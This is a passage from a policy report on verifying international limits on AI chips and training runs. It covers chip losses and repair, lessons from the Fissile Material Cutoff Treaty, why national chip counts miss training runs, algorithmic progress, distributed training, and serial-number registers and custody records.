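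Repairs also make chip losses hard to predict, especially in China. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, so smuggled chips might fail permanently more often than legal ones. But GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair such hardware.

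When a board fails, its logic die may still work. If a repair shop moves the die to another board, the chip returns to service, possibly under that board's serial number. A shop can also combine parts from two broken servers into one that works. Inspectors would have to count spare machines as well. Lablup's cluster kept 3 of its 63 servers as spares, and a country could declare a much larger reserve as ordinary backup.

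### Proof that a chip is gone

A country could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. The 108,000 H100e difference in China's case could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half hours at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

Inspectors could compare reported losses with those of similar fleets, but an unusual number wouldn't prove cheating. If 100,000 chips fail independently at a rate of 3% a year, about 3,000 would fail in a year, and chance would rarely move that total by more than about 100. A report of 5,000 failures would therefore need an explanation, but there might be an honest one, such as a hot building or a faulty batch. On the Titan supercomputer, one defective type of component affected GPUs throughout the machine.

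The safer rule would keep a chip in the declared stock until inspectors confirmed its destruction. They could match serial numbers to the factory record, test a sample of the supposedly dead chips, and then watch the owner crush or shred them. The owner would have to destroy both the logic die and the HBM, because a repair shop might reuse either one. A photograph of a broken circuit board or an entry in a maintenance log wouldn't be enough proof.

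When an owner sends a faulty chip abroad under warranty and receives a new one, inspectors should record both an export and an import. If they recorded only one of these, their total would be off by one chip. The manufacturer might repair the returned chip and sell it again, so inspectors couldn't treat it as destroyed just because it had left the country.

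## The comparison with a fissile material cutoff

The proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT), which diplomats have debated for more than thirty years, would ban new production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which sustains the explosive chain reaction. The reasoning for the treaty resembles the case for counting AI chips, since both would control a scarce ingredient at the plants that make it. Most versions of the treaty would not cover material that countries already have, and chip production monitoring has much the same gap.

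### What a cutoff would ban

Countries obtain fissile material by enriching uranium or producing plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which reprocessing plants separate from the used fuel.

The UN General Assembly (1993) recommended negotiating an "internationally and effectively verifiable treaty" against producing fissile material for weapons. It asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to help examine how verification might work, but it made no request about existing stocks.

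Article I of the United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) would bar parties from producing fissile material for weapons once the treaty was in force, and from using any material produced after that date in weapons. Article II defines production as separating fissile material from irradiated fuel, enriching uranium to 20% or more, or raising the share of plutonium-239 in plutonium. Work on older material doesn't count as production, as long as it doesn't increase the total quantity. A country could therefore melt the plutonium from an old warhead and cast it into a new one.

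The definition works well for one kind of existing stock. The plutonium in a country's used reactor fuel may have formed decades ago, but separating it for weapons after the treaty took effect would still break the ban. Drafters of a chip agreement could similarly define production as joining a logic die to its memory. The 2.9 million TSMC dies that Huawei reportedly obtained would then count as new chips when a packaging plant finished them. If the agreement instead defined production as printing wafers, Huawei could finish and use all of those dies without any of them counting as new production.

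The American draft includes no inspections. Parties would rely on their own intelligence, consult one another about suspicions and, if necessary, go to the UN Security Council. The treaty would last 15 years unless the parties agreed to extend it, and a party could withdraw on three months' notice.

### The material that would remain

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material at the start of 2025. The panel treats material as unavailable for weapons if a country produced it outside a weapons programme or has promised not to use it in weapons.

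| | HEU (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| **Total** | **1,240** | **570** |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | about 8 | 165 |

Inspectors or foreign monitors therefore cover less than a tenth of the total and less than 1% of the HEU. The plutonium is very unevenly divided among countries.

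| Country | Plutonium in weapons or available for them (tonnes) | Other separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | 106 |
| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 |
| France | 6 | 99.5 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 |
| China | 3 | 0.04 (declared for 2016) |
| India | less than 1 | 10 |
| Japan | none | 44.4 |

(For Russia's second figure, IPFM gives 116.1 tonnes, but the parts it lists add up to 106.1, which also fits its world total better.)

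France shows how little a production ban can constrain a country that already has enough material. It has stopped making fissile material for weapons, yet President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal of 290 warheads, according to The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*. According to IPFM, France has said it will make new weapons as necessary from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s. For planning purposes, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, which is probably more than a modern warhead needs. At 8 kilograms each, the existing 290 warheads would contain about 2.3 of France's 6 tonnes. The rest would be enough for another 460, so France could more than double its arsenal without breaking a cutoff.

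### Why countries disagree about stocks

Countries disagreed about whether to include existing stocks before negotiations began. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms that everyone could accept. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (1995) records that some delegations thought the talks should cover only future production, some wanted past production included, and others also wanted to discuss how countries manage their material. Shannon repeated the General Assembly's wording and added that any delegation could still raise the other issues.

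Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt had held out for an explicit reference to stockpiles, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and India replied that the 1993 resolution covered only future production. Earlier resolutions that included stockpiles had passed the General Assembly by large majorities but never by consensus.

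Shannon's compromise allowed the Conference to start negotiating without settling what the treaty would cover. It has negotiated only once, for a couple of weeks in August 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Unveils Draft Fissile Material Treaty*. Members agreed on a new programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan blocked its implementation. The two camps use different names for the treaty, "Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty" and "Fissile Material Treaty" (IPFM 2009). IPFM put "Cutoff" in brackets in the title of its own draft.

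Pakistan's main objection is that a cutoff would make existing inequalities permanent. In 2025, Pakistan told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that such a treaty would be "cost-free" for its main advocates and would do nothing for disarmament. Stockpile and production figures largely support this. Pakistan has less than a tonne of plutonium for weapons, while Russia has 88 tonnes. The United States has made no fissile material for weapons since 1988, so it would give up very little under a ban.

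Pakistan also objects to regional inequalities, in practice with India. India has 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which fuels its first breeder reactor and which IPFM doesn't count as directly available for weapons. But only about 0.4 tonnes of India's plutonium is under IAEA safeguards, and a country can make a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium. A Pakistani planner would have to consider that a cutoff could leave India with material for more than a thousand extra weapons. Pakistan has proposed an alternative treaty that includes existing stocks.

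Pakistan's position is also convenient, since it still produces both plutonium and HEU for weapons, and every year without a treaty lets it reduce the inequality it complains about. But Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, makes the same demand. In 2025 its delegate said a treaty must cover existing stockpiles to be "balanced, effective and credible", according to a United Nations transcript.

The argument for leaving stocks out is mainly practical. In the United States' *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006), American officials argued that a treaty would be hard enough to negotiate even with realistic aims. A country that includes its stocks might also have to reveal how much material its warheads contain, which is usually secret. The officials also opposed verification, because they thought that even very intrusive inspections would not give high confidence that countries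 had stopped production, and that weak inspections could create a false sense of security. The Obama administration dropped this opposition in 2009.

A narrow cutoff would still have some effect. India and Pakistan would have to stop producing fissile material for weapons, as would Israel, which IPFM believes still makes plutonium. The cutoff could also constrain China. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research centre, a US representative said China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on production for weapons.

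There was little sign of progress toward a cutoff treaty in 2026. The agenda of the Conference on Disarmament (2026) has no separate item on fissile material, although the 1998 talks took place under the broader item on the nuclear arms race. Pakistan held the final presidency of the 2026 session (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). Its representative cautioned against blaming the long impasse on the Conference's machinery (Associated Press of Pakistan, *International security environment deteriorated markedly*, 2026). In 2025, Pakistan had said that Shannon's mandate had "outlived its utility".

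### Declarations and safeguards

The simplest remedy for an unknown stock is to have each country declare it. Several countries already report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA voluntarily. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that Britain declared 116.8 tonnes of its own plutonium and 24.1 tonnes that it stores for others, mostly Japan. Chip declarations would also benefit from listing ownership separately from location.

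Voluntary reports can stop at any time. China declared 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016 and, as of March 2026, had submitted nothing for 2017 to 2024. The last figure is too old to be much use for estimating China's present stock, and the IAEA cannot compel China to update it.

Inspectors would also have to check what a country declares. A UN resolution in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) refers to verifying the "correctness and completeness" of baseline declarations by states that have given up nuclear weapons. A declaration is correct if the declared material is there, which inspectors can check by visiting the store and measuring it. It is complete if the country has left nothing out, which is much harder to check because the missing material could be anywhere. A Chinese declaration of 1.4 million H100e could be correct and still omit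 every smuggled chip.

A second remedy is for countries to declare that some of their material exceeds military needs and place it under safeguards. Inspectors can then count it, seal it and check that nobody has taken it back. This doesn't require a complete baseline, so countries can start while the rest of their stock is still secret. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia promised not to use some of their material in weapons, and they eliminated part of that material.

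Those promises have not held up well. Russia suspended its participation in a joint plutonium disposal agreement in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. The United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. Most American plutonium outside the weapons category is still in the form of weapon components. Another agreement gives the United States the right to monitor about 15 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium, but IPFM thinks it unlikely that inspections are taking place.

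The American HEU programme has been more durable, because the United States continues to mix some of its surplus HEU with less enriched uranium. A country that wanted the mixture for weapons would have to enrich it again. The equivalent for chips is to destroy them under supervision. If the chips were only sealed in a warehouse, their owner could break the seals and soon use the chips again.

### Nuclear archaeology

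Inspectors can test whether a country's declaration is complete by estimating how much fissile material the country has produced. The American physicist Steve Fetter set out techniques for this in 1993 under the name nuclear archaeology. These techniques use traces that production leaves in equipment and waste.

For a plutonium reactor, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Neutrons in the core turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The same neutrons strike the core's permanent parts, such as its graphite blocks.
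2. Those neutrons change the proportions of different isotopes among trace elements in the graphite. The longer and harder the reactor has run, the larger the change.
3. Inspectors take samples from many places in the core, measure the isotopes and calculate how many neutrons passed through each part.
4. A computer model of the reactor converts that total into an estimate of the plutonium it produced, which inspectors compare with the country's records.

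Enrichment leaves a different kind of trace, found in its depleted uranium waste. The proportions of uranium-234 and uranium-235 in this waste depend on whether the plant made HEU or ordinary reactor fuel, so inspectors can use them to check whether a container of waste matches its declared history.

The amount a country has failed to explain is then:

**unexplained material = estimated production − declared stock − declared uses and losses**

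The estimate has to be very accurate, because the stocks are large and a bomb needs little material. Russia has about 194 tonnes of separated plutonium. If nuclear archaeology and records together left an uncertainty of even 2%, that would be 3.9 tonnes, more than IPFM's estimate for China's entire military stock. Archaeology also cannot locate the missing material. It works best at a reactor whose core is intact and whose operators kept good records, and a country can destroy both the core and the records.

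A chip fab has no obvious counterpart to the graphite. An etching machine may show how long it has run, but it could have spent that time on phone processors. Inspectors reconstructing past chip production would probably have to depend on business records of wafer starts, test results, HBM deliveries and packaging yields. These records have one advantage over those of a secret weapons programme, which is that many, such as those of TSMC and Samsung, are outside the country whose stock is in question. For dies made by SMIC, however, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records.

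### Where the comparison holds

Chip production monitoring has much the same baseline problem as a fissile material cutoff, because neither covers stocks made before it began. France could build hundreds of warheads from old plutonium, and Huawei has been finishing chips from old dies and memory.

An unknown baseline also makes a production limit harder to enforce. If inspectors discovered an undeclared tonne of plutonium a few years after a cutoff, the country could claim to have made it before the treaty, which would be legal under the American draft. An undeclared cluster of chips would present the same problem less often, because a country couldn't plausibly claim that a chip model released in 2028 belonged to a 2027 baseline. For an older model still in production, inspectors would need serial numbers from the factory.

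Counting chips or fissile material doesn't show what the owner is doing with them. IPFM's figure of 140 tonnes combines plutonium in weapons with plutonium available for them, and it doesn't give the number of warheads. A cutoff would also allow a country to keep making highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors, so inspectors who found an enrichment plant running would still have to trace where the uranium went.

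The same political dispute could also arise over chips. By the rough estimates used here, the United States has about 14 million H100e and China 1.8 million, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. An agreement that stopped all production but did nothing about existing stocks would leave that ratio about the same, and China could make nearly the same argument as Pakistan.

With chips, however, the ratio could change quickly if production continued. If the agreement allowed each country to add 2 million H100e a year, then after three years, ignoring failures, the United States would have 20 million and China 7.8 million, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Equal quotas would therefore favour China, while quotas proportional to existing stocks would favour the United States. Even if the text left out existing stocks, negotiators would still argue about them when setting the quotas.

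### Where the comparison weakens

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235's is far longer. Over the 15-year term of the American draft treaty, a country's stock of plutonium-239 would lose about 0.04% to decay. Chips fail much sooner. At a constant loss of 3% a year, 63% of them would still work after 15 years, and at 9% a year, 24% would. Applying either rate over 15 years is an extrapolation.

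This makes waiting more reasonable for chips than for plutonium, but the wait could be very long. At the 9% rate, China's 1.8 million H100e would still be about 440,000 after 15 years. Shrinking to 18,000 H100e would take almost 49 years, and even that stock could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within a day. Chips also fall behind only if somebody makes better ones, so if production stopped everywhere, a 2026 chip would still be among the world's best ten years later.

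The strongest reason to expect more from monitoring chip production than from a fissile cutoff is that annual production is much larger relative to the existing stock for chips than for fissile material. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each have less than a tonne of plutonium for weapons. Even if all four doubled their stocks, the world's military plutonium would grow by less than 3%. By contrast, Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about half the computing power now in China, and worldwide sales of computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. A fissile cutoff would come after the largest producers had made what they wanted, whereas a limit on chip production could still prevent most of the computing power that would otherwise exist a few years from now.

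Factory monitoring may also be easier for chips than for fissile material. The 2006 white paper expressed doubt that inspectors could reliably detect secret production of fissile material, and countries have built secret nuclear facilities. Advanced chip fabs are harder to hide than these facilities, at least for now.

The comparison is less encouraging once chips leave the factory. A country must possess plutonium to make a bomb with it, so inspectors who know where the plutonium is know a good deal about who could use it. But chips can be rented and used over a network, so inspectors who know exactly where they are may still not know who is using them.

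Chips can also move between lawful and banned uses much faster than fissile material can. To divert civilian plutonium, a country would have to remove it from a store or a reactor's fuel supply, convert it to metal if necessary and shape it into weapon parts. That takes at least days and usually longer, which gives inspectors a chance to notice a broken seal or a missing container. Data centre operators can stop serving a chatbot and start a prohibited training run within an hour, without moving the chips. Inspectors could seal idle chips, but monthly visits would be of little use for chips in service.

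### What nuclear inspections suggest for AI

The most detailed study of this precedent is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which reviews the verification of nonproliferation treaties, US–Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. In each category, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

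The IAEA's original approach to nonproliferation concentrated on the facilities that countries declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious places elsewhere. Monitoring only chip factories would share an important weakness with the original approach, because inspectors would know a lot about declared plants and very little about anything else.

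Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large training runs. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that governments have managed before, but only after substantial preparation. Researchers would need to develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would need to set up an initial, incomplete system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

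Data-centre locations can be sensitive, but nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of AI inspections at or below the cost that countries accept for nonproliferation. In 2023, however, Baker thought governments would be less willing to pay for AI inspections because AI security was a fairly low priority for them, though this might change.

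The precedents in the study give little support to monitoring production alone. Under the nonproliferation treaties, countries without nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, so inspectors start with a baseline. The US–Russian treaties with inspections also required declarations of existing weapons. A record of "no known major failures" wouldn't include violations that nobody detected. Baker's optimism about AI rests on verification mechanisms built into the chips, which could report on use as well as location.

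Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system is nevertheless the best argument from nuclear verification for monitoring chip factories first. All the strongest verification systems in the study grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every declared nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

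Supporters of a fissile material cutoff have presented it as a useful first step, but Pakistan has refused to accept it without a commitment on existing stocks. The countries with the largest stocks would have less reason to negotiate about them once a cutoff had stopped others from catching up. China could reasonably have the same worry about a chip agreement that capped production first and promised to deal with existing chips later.

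## Why a chip count does not show what is trained

An exact count of China's working chips, including those it rents abroad, would let inspectors calculate the most computing that Chinese developers could do in a year. Inspectors still couldn't tell whether anyone had carried out a large training run, because such a run needs only a small share of a big country's chips.

### How few chips a large run needs

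The size of a training run in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that peak they reach and the time they run. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore need about 325 H100s. A run a hundred times larger would need about 32,500, which is 1.2% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China can use.

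Some researchers think intelligence agencies could estimate China's total to within 5%. Even then, the error could be as large as 140,000 H100e, in theory enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days, that capacity could supply slightly more computing time than what Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, estimates all AI training in China uses in a year.

However, 40% of peak is optimistic for China. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At those rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 37,000 to 87,000 chips, and the 5% error could hide one to three complete runs.

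The type of chip also matters. H100e measures 8-bit speed, so it matches the 16-bit speeds used here only for some chips. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so the same run would take about 217,000 of them, which would be much harder to keep working together. Another million or so of the 2.8 million H100e are rented chips, spread across several countries and cloud providers.

These caveats reduce the number of training runs that a counting error could hide, but China would still have enough suitable chips for at least one. It legally bought about 116,000 H800s. If they all still worked and were in one place, they could complete one run of 10^26 FLOP at 15% of peak performance, or three at 35%.

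### Equal totals, unequal clusters

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates the problem by comparing two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest models, closely linked in a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, most of them old or weak. It has only 50,000 of the newest models, spread over several clusters.

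Nvidiana could train much larger models, for three reasons. Its newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, but a measure of 8-bit performance does not count this gain. They also read their memory faster, at 8 terabytes per second for a Blackwell chip against 3.2 for Huawei's 910C. Finally, each of Nvidiana's chips does more of the work, so the chips exchange less data over the network, which is slow compared with memory. In a server with eight B200s, the chips can read 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another.

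ChinaTalk concludes that Huaweiopolis could not train the next generation of leading models, however many weak chips it added. That may be true of a commercial race, but it would not reassure a treaty inspector. If the 50,000 newest chips were B200s, they would equal about 125,000 H100e. In one cluster, they would probably be more than enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### One set of chips, many uses

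AI developers use the same chips for several kinds of work. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Developers also run small experiments, use one model to write training data for another, and serve finished models to customers. A chip count limits the total:

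**available computing = serving + experiments + generated data + reinforcement learning + pre-training + idle time**

A chip count does not show how a developer divides its total computing power among different uses, and the division can change from one day to the next. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to separate from serving because much of it consists of a model generating text.

Anthropic's stock-market filing describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Total compute spending grew 3.8-fold over that year, while spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. An inspector who knew only the total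 would have missed the shift toward research. OpenAI shifted the other way, from giving research a larger share of its computing in 2024 to splitting it about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Even within research, the final run that produces a finished model accounts for a fairly small part of spending. Denain and Wu compared three companies' research spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models.

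| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because they usually keep chips busier than experiments do. Even so, each company could have done much larger final runs without acquiring more chips, by giving up some of its other research. A country that broke an agreement might find this easy because, as Denain and Wu point out, a developer who learns from the leaders what works can skip much of the costly exploration.

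The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, twice the growth factor for chip sales. There is room for this to continue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and social media recommendation systems.

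A freeze on chip production would therefore not immediately stop training runs from growing. All of China's 2.8 million H100e, running for 90 days at 40% of peak, could do 86 times the computing of a 10^26 FLOP run. If the largest Chinese run were that size and its successors grew fivefold a year, they would need every chip in a little under three years. In practice, growth would hit limits sooner, because the chips belong to many companies and many are poorly suited to training. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than half of what ChinaTalk attributes to all of China.

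### Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years:

**chips needed = chips needed today ÷ a^t**

Several estimates put a at about 3 or 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's finding that the computing needed halves about every eight months (2.8-fold a year), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold. But the rate could be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be 60-fold.

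The table shows how many H100s a developer would need, running for 90 days at 40% of peak, to match a model that takes 32,500 of them today.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 3,250 | 325 | 33 |
| 60-fold | 540 | 9 | less than 1 |

The last row suggests that a 60-fold rate couldn't continue for long. After three years, a single H100 would need about two weeks to match a model that had taken 32,500 H100s three months to train.

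MIRI's method also may not measure the progress of the leading developers. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Developers may have trained some of these models on the output of stronger ones, and the compute totals wouldn't include what was used to produce the stronger models. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. The higher rates are therefore more relevant to developers who are catching up, which would include most countries that train models in secret.

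*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress under a treaty. Some improvements save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. The computing used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from larger runs. That part might stop if an agreement kept runs from growing.

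Direct comparisons of models trained with similar amounts of computing give widely varying estimates of how quickly capability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Even at the lower estimates, algorithmic progress would quickly outweigh chip failures. If production stopped and 9% of chips failed each year, about 75% would still work after three years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall 27-fold over the same period, so the surviving chips could train about 20 times as many models of today's standard as the full stock can now. To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on chips or training runs, and agree on how fast algorithms were improving. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*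 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if inspectors can prove that a run stayed below a certain number of operations, governments need a separate analysis of whether that number keeps the risk low.

### Training across several sites

Scher and Thiergart think several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so the 32,500 chips could be split among seven sites. They expect developers to keep using a few big data centres where large runs are legal, but they expect violators of a ban to spread the work out to avoid detection.

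The main difficulty is moving data between the sites. Suppose each site trains a copy of a model with 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of updates is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Chips in a single cluster typically share updates at least once a minute, so sites on the same schedule would spend most of their time waiting for data.

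Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site work alone for longer. If the sites exchanged updates once an hour, sending them would take only about 4% of the time. But the copies of the model would diverge between updates, so the combined model might learn less from the same amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. It is uncertain how much efficiency a secret developer would lose, but a state with chips to spare could accept a large loss.

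For that reason, Scher and Thiergart say it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues likewise want inspectors to rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. A correct national total doesn't show whether the chips are in one place or spread out, or whether their owners have linked them for a single training run.

### What Chinese developers use their chips for

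In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied advertisements from six companies, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their best guess is that the companies use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. One ByteDance job involves serving models with software written specifically for Nvidia chips. Another favours applicants who know how to use Huawei's or Cambricon's chips for serving and training.

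The advertisements support only part of that guess. They show which skills the companies want, but not how many chips of each kind the companies have or how much work each kind does. Wu and colleagues also found no mention in them of renting foreign computing power.

The known exceptions include training large models further after pre-training, and training small models from start to finish. Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters, entirely on domestic chips. Wu and colleagues think Z.ai's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger.

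Model documentation is also incomplete. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. For at least 40%, it found no sign of which chips the developer had used for training. Nvidia appeared most often, but the study's software treats a mention of Nvidia's CUDA programming system as strong evidence, and such a mention may only concern how to run a finished model. Among the notable developers, only Z.ai disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The paper also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical documents.

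The strongest evidence that domestic chips can pre-train a large model comes from LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced at the end of June 2026, shortly after Wu and colleagues published their study. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan says in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that it did all the training on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialised AI chips. It describes the system as a 50,000-chip domestic cluster, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*.

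Meituan has not named the chip. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that outsiders inferred from clues such as the amount of memory that it was Huawei's 910C. If they are right, the "domestic" chip may be partly foreign-made, because many 910Cs contain TSMC dies and foreign memory.

Meituan's figures also give a rough idea of how misleading a chip count can be. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, LongCat-2.0 would have needed about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much as the run in the example above. Meituan says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means 2 million, each chip averaged about 58 trillion operations per second, or around 7.5% of a 910C's 16-bit peak. A cluster of 3,250 H100s running at 40% of peak could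 have done the same work in 90 days.

The 7.5% is uncertain because Meituan's statement is vague and the rule of thumb leaves out some work, such as the extra computing for very long texts. But if it is roughly right, an inspector who converted the 50,000 chips to 40,000 H100e and assumed they ran at 40% of peak would have overestimated the size of the run about fivefold. LongCat-2.0 shows that domestic chips can probably pre-train a very large model, though perhaps not efficiently.

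Most other developers probably still depend on Nvidia chips for their largest training runs. Corvino thinks China's training clusters need Nvidia's best hardware, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, and some developers train abroad. Counting the chips made in Chinese factories may therefore reveal least about the runs that parties to an agreement would most want to limit.

Domestic chips can still make those training runs possible indirectly. If Chinese companies moved the inference done on 40,000 H800s onto Huawei chips, they would free enough H800s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 35% of peak. Inspectors at Huawei's packaging plants would have counted the new chips correctly but have no record of the training run.

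## Finding and counting the chips in service

Inspectors would have to follow each chip after it left the plant, and find those already in use, to fill the gaps in a factory count. Registers, custody records, site visits and location checks can do this for chips that a country declares. Finding undeclared chips takes other, much less reliable methods.

### A register of serial numbers

A baseline would be easier to check if it were a register rather than a total. Owners would list each chip's model, serial number, location and operator, and inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records:

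**chips to explain = chips on the maker's list − chips declared − confirmed exports − confirmed destruction**

For the Nvidia chips that China bought legally, this comparison could begin as soon as Nvidia handed over its records. It would be weaker for Huawei's chips, because Huawei and most of the chips' owners are in China, the country under inspection. Smuggled chips would be on Nvidia's list under the name of a buyer in another country, so they would look like chips missing from Malaysia or Thailand, and nothing in the register would show that they were in China.

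A repair shop can move a die to another board, so a printed serial number doesn't prove a chip's identity. Nvidia's newer chips can identify themselves. Each one signs a report on its condition using a certificate stored on the chip, and an online service checks the signature, according to Nvidia's description of its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool. The tool can do this for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. None of the six models in ChinaTalk's count of China's legal imports could be identified this way.

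### Custody from factory to data centre

If the sender, carrier and receiver each signed for the same serial numbers, a missing shipment should be noticed within days. Many of these records already exist, and Gigabyte used them to trace the rack found in Shanghai. But usually no independent party checks the shipment at its destination. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Such paperwork can look complete to anyone who doesn't visit the stated address.

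Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. A visit can show that chips are unaccounted for, as at Megaspeed, but not where they went. Custody records don't cover chips delivered before the records began.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

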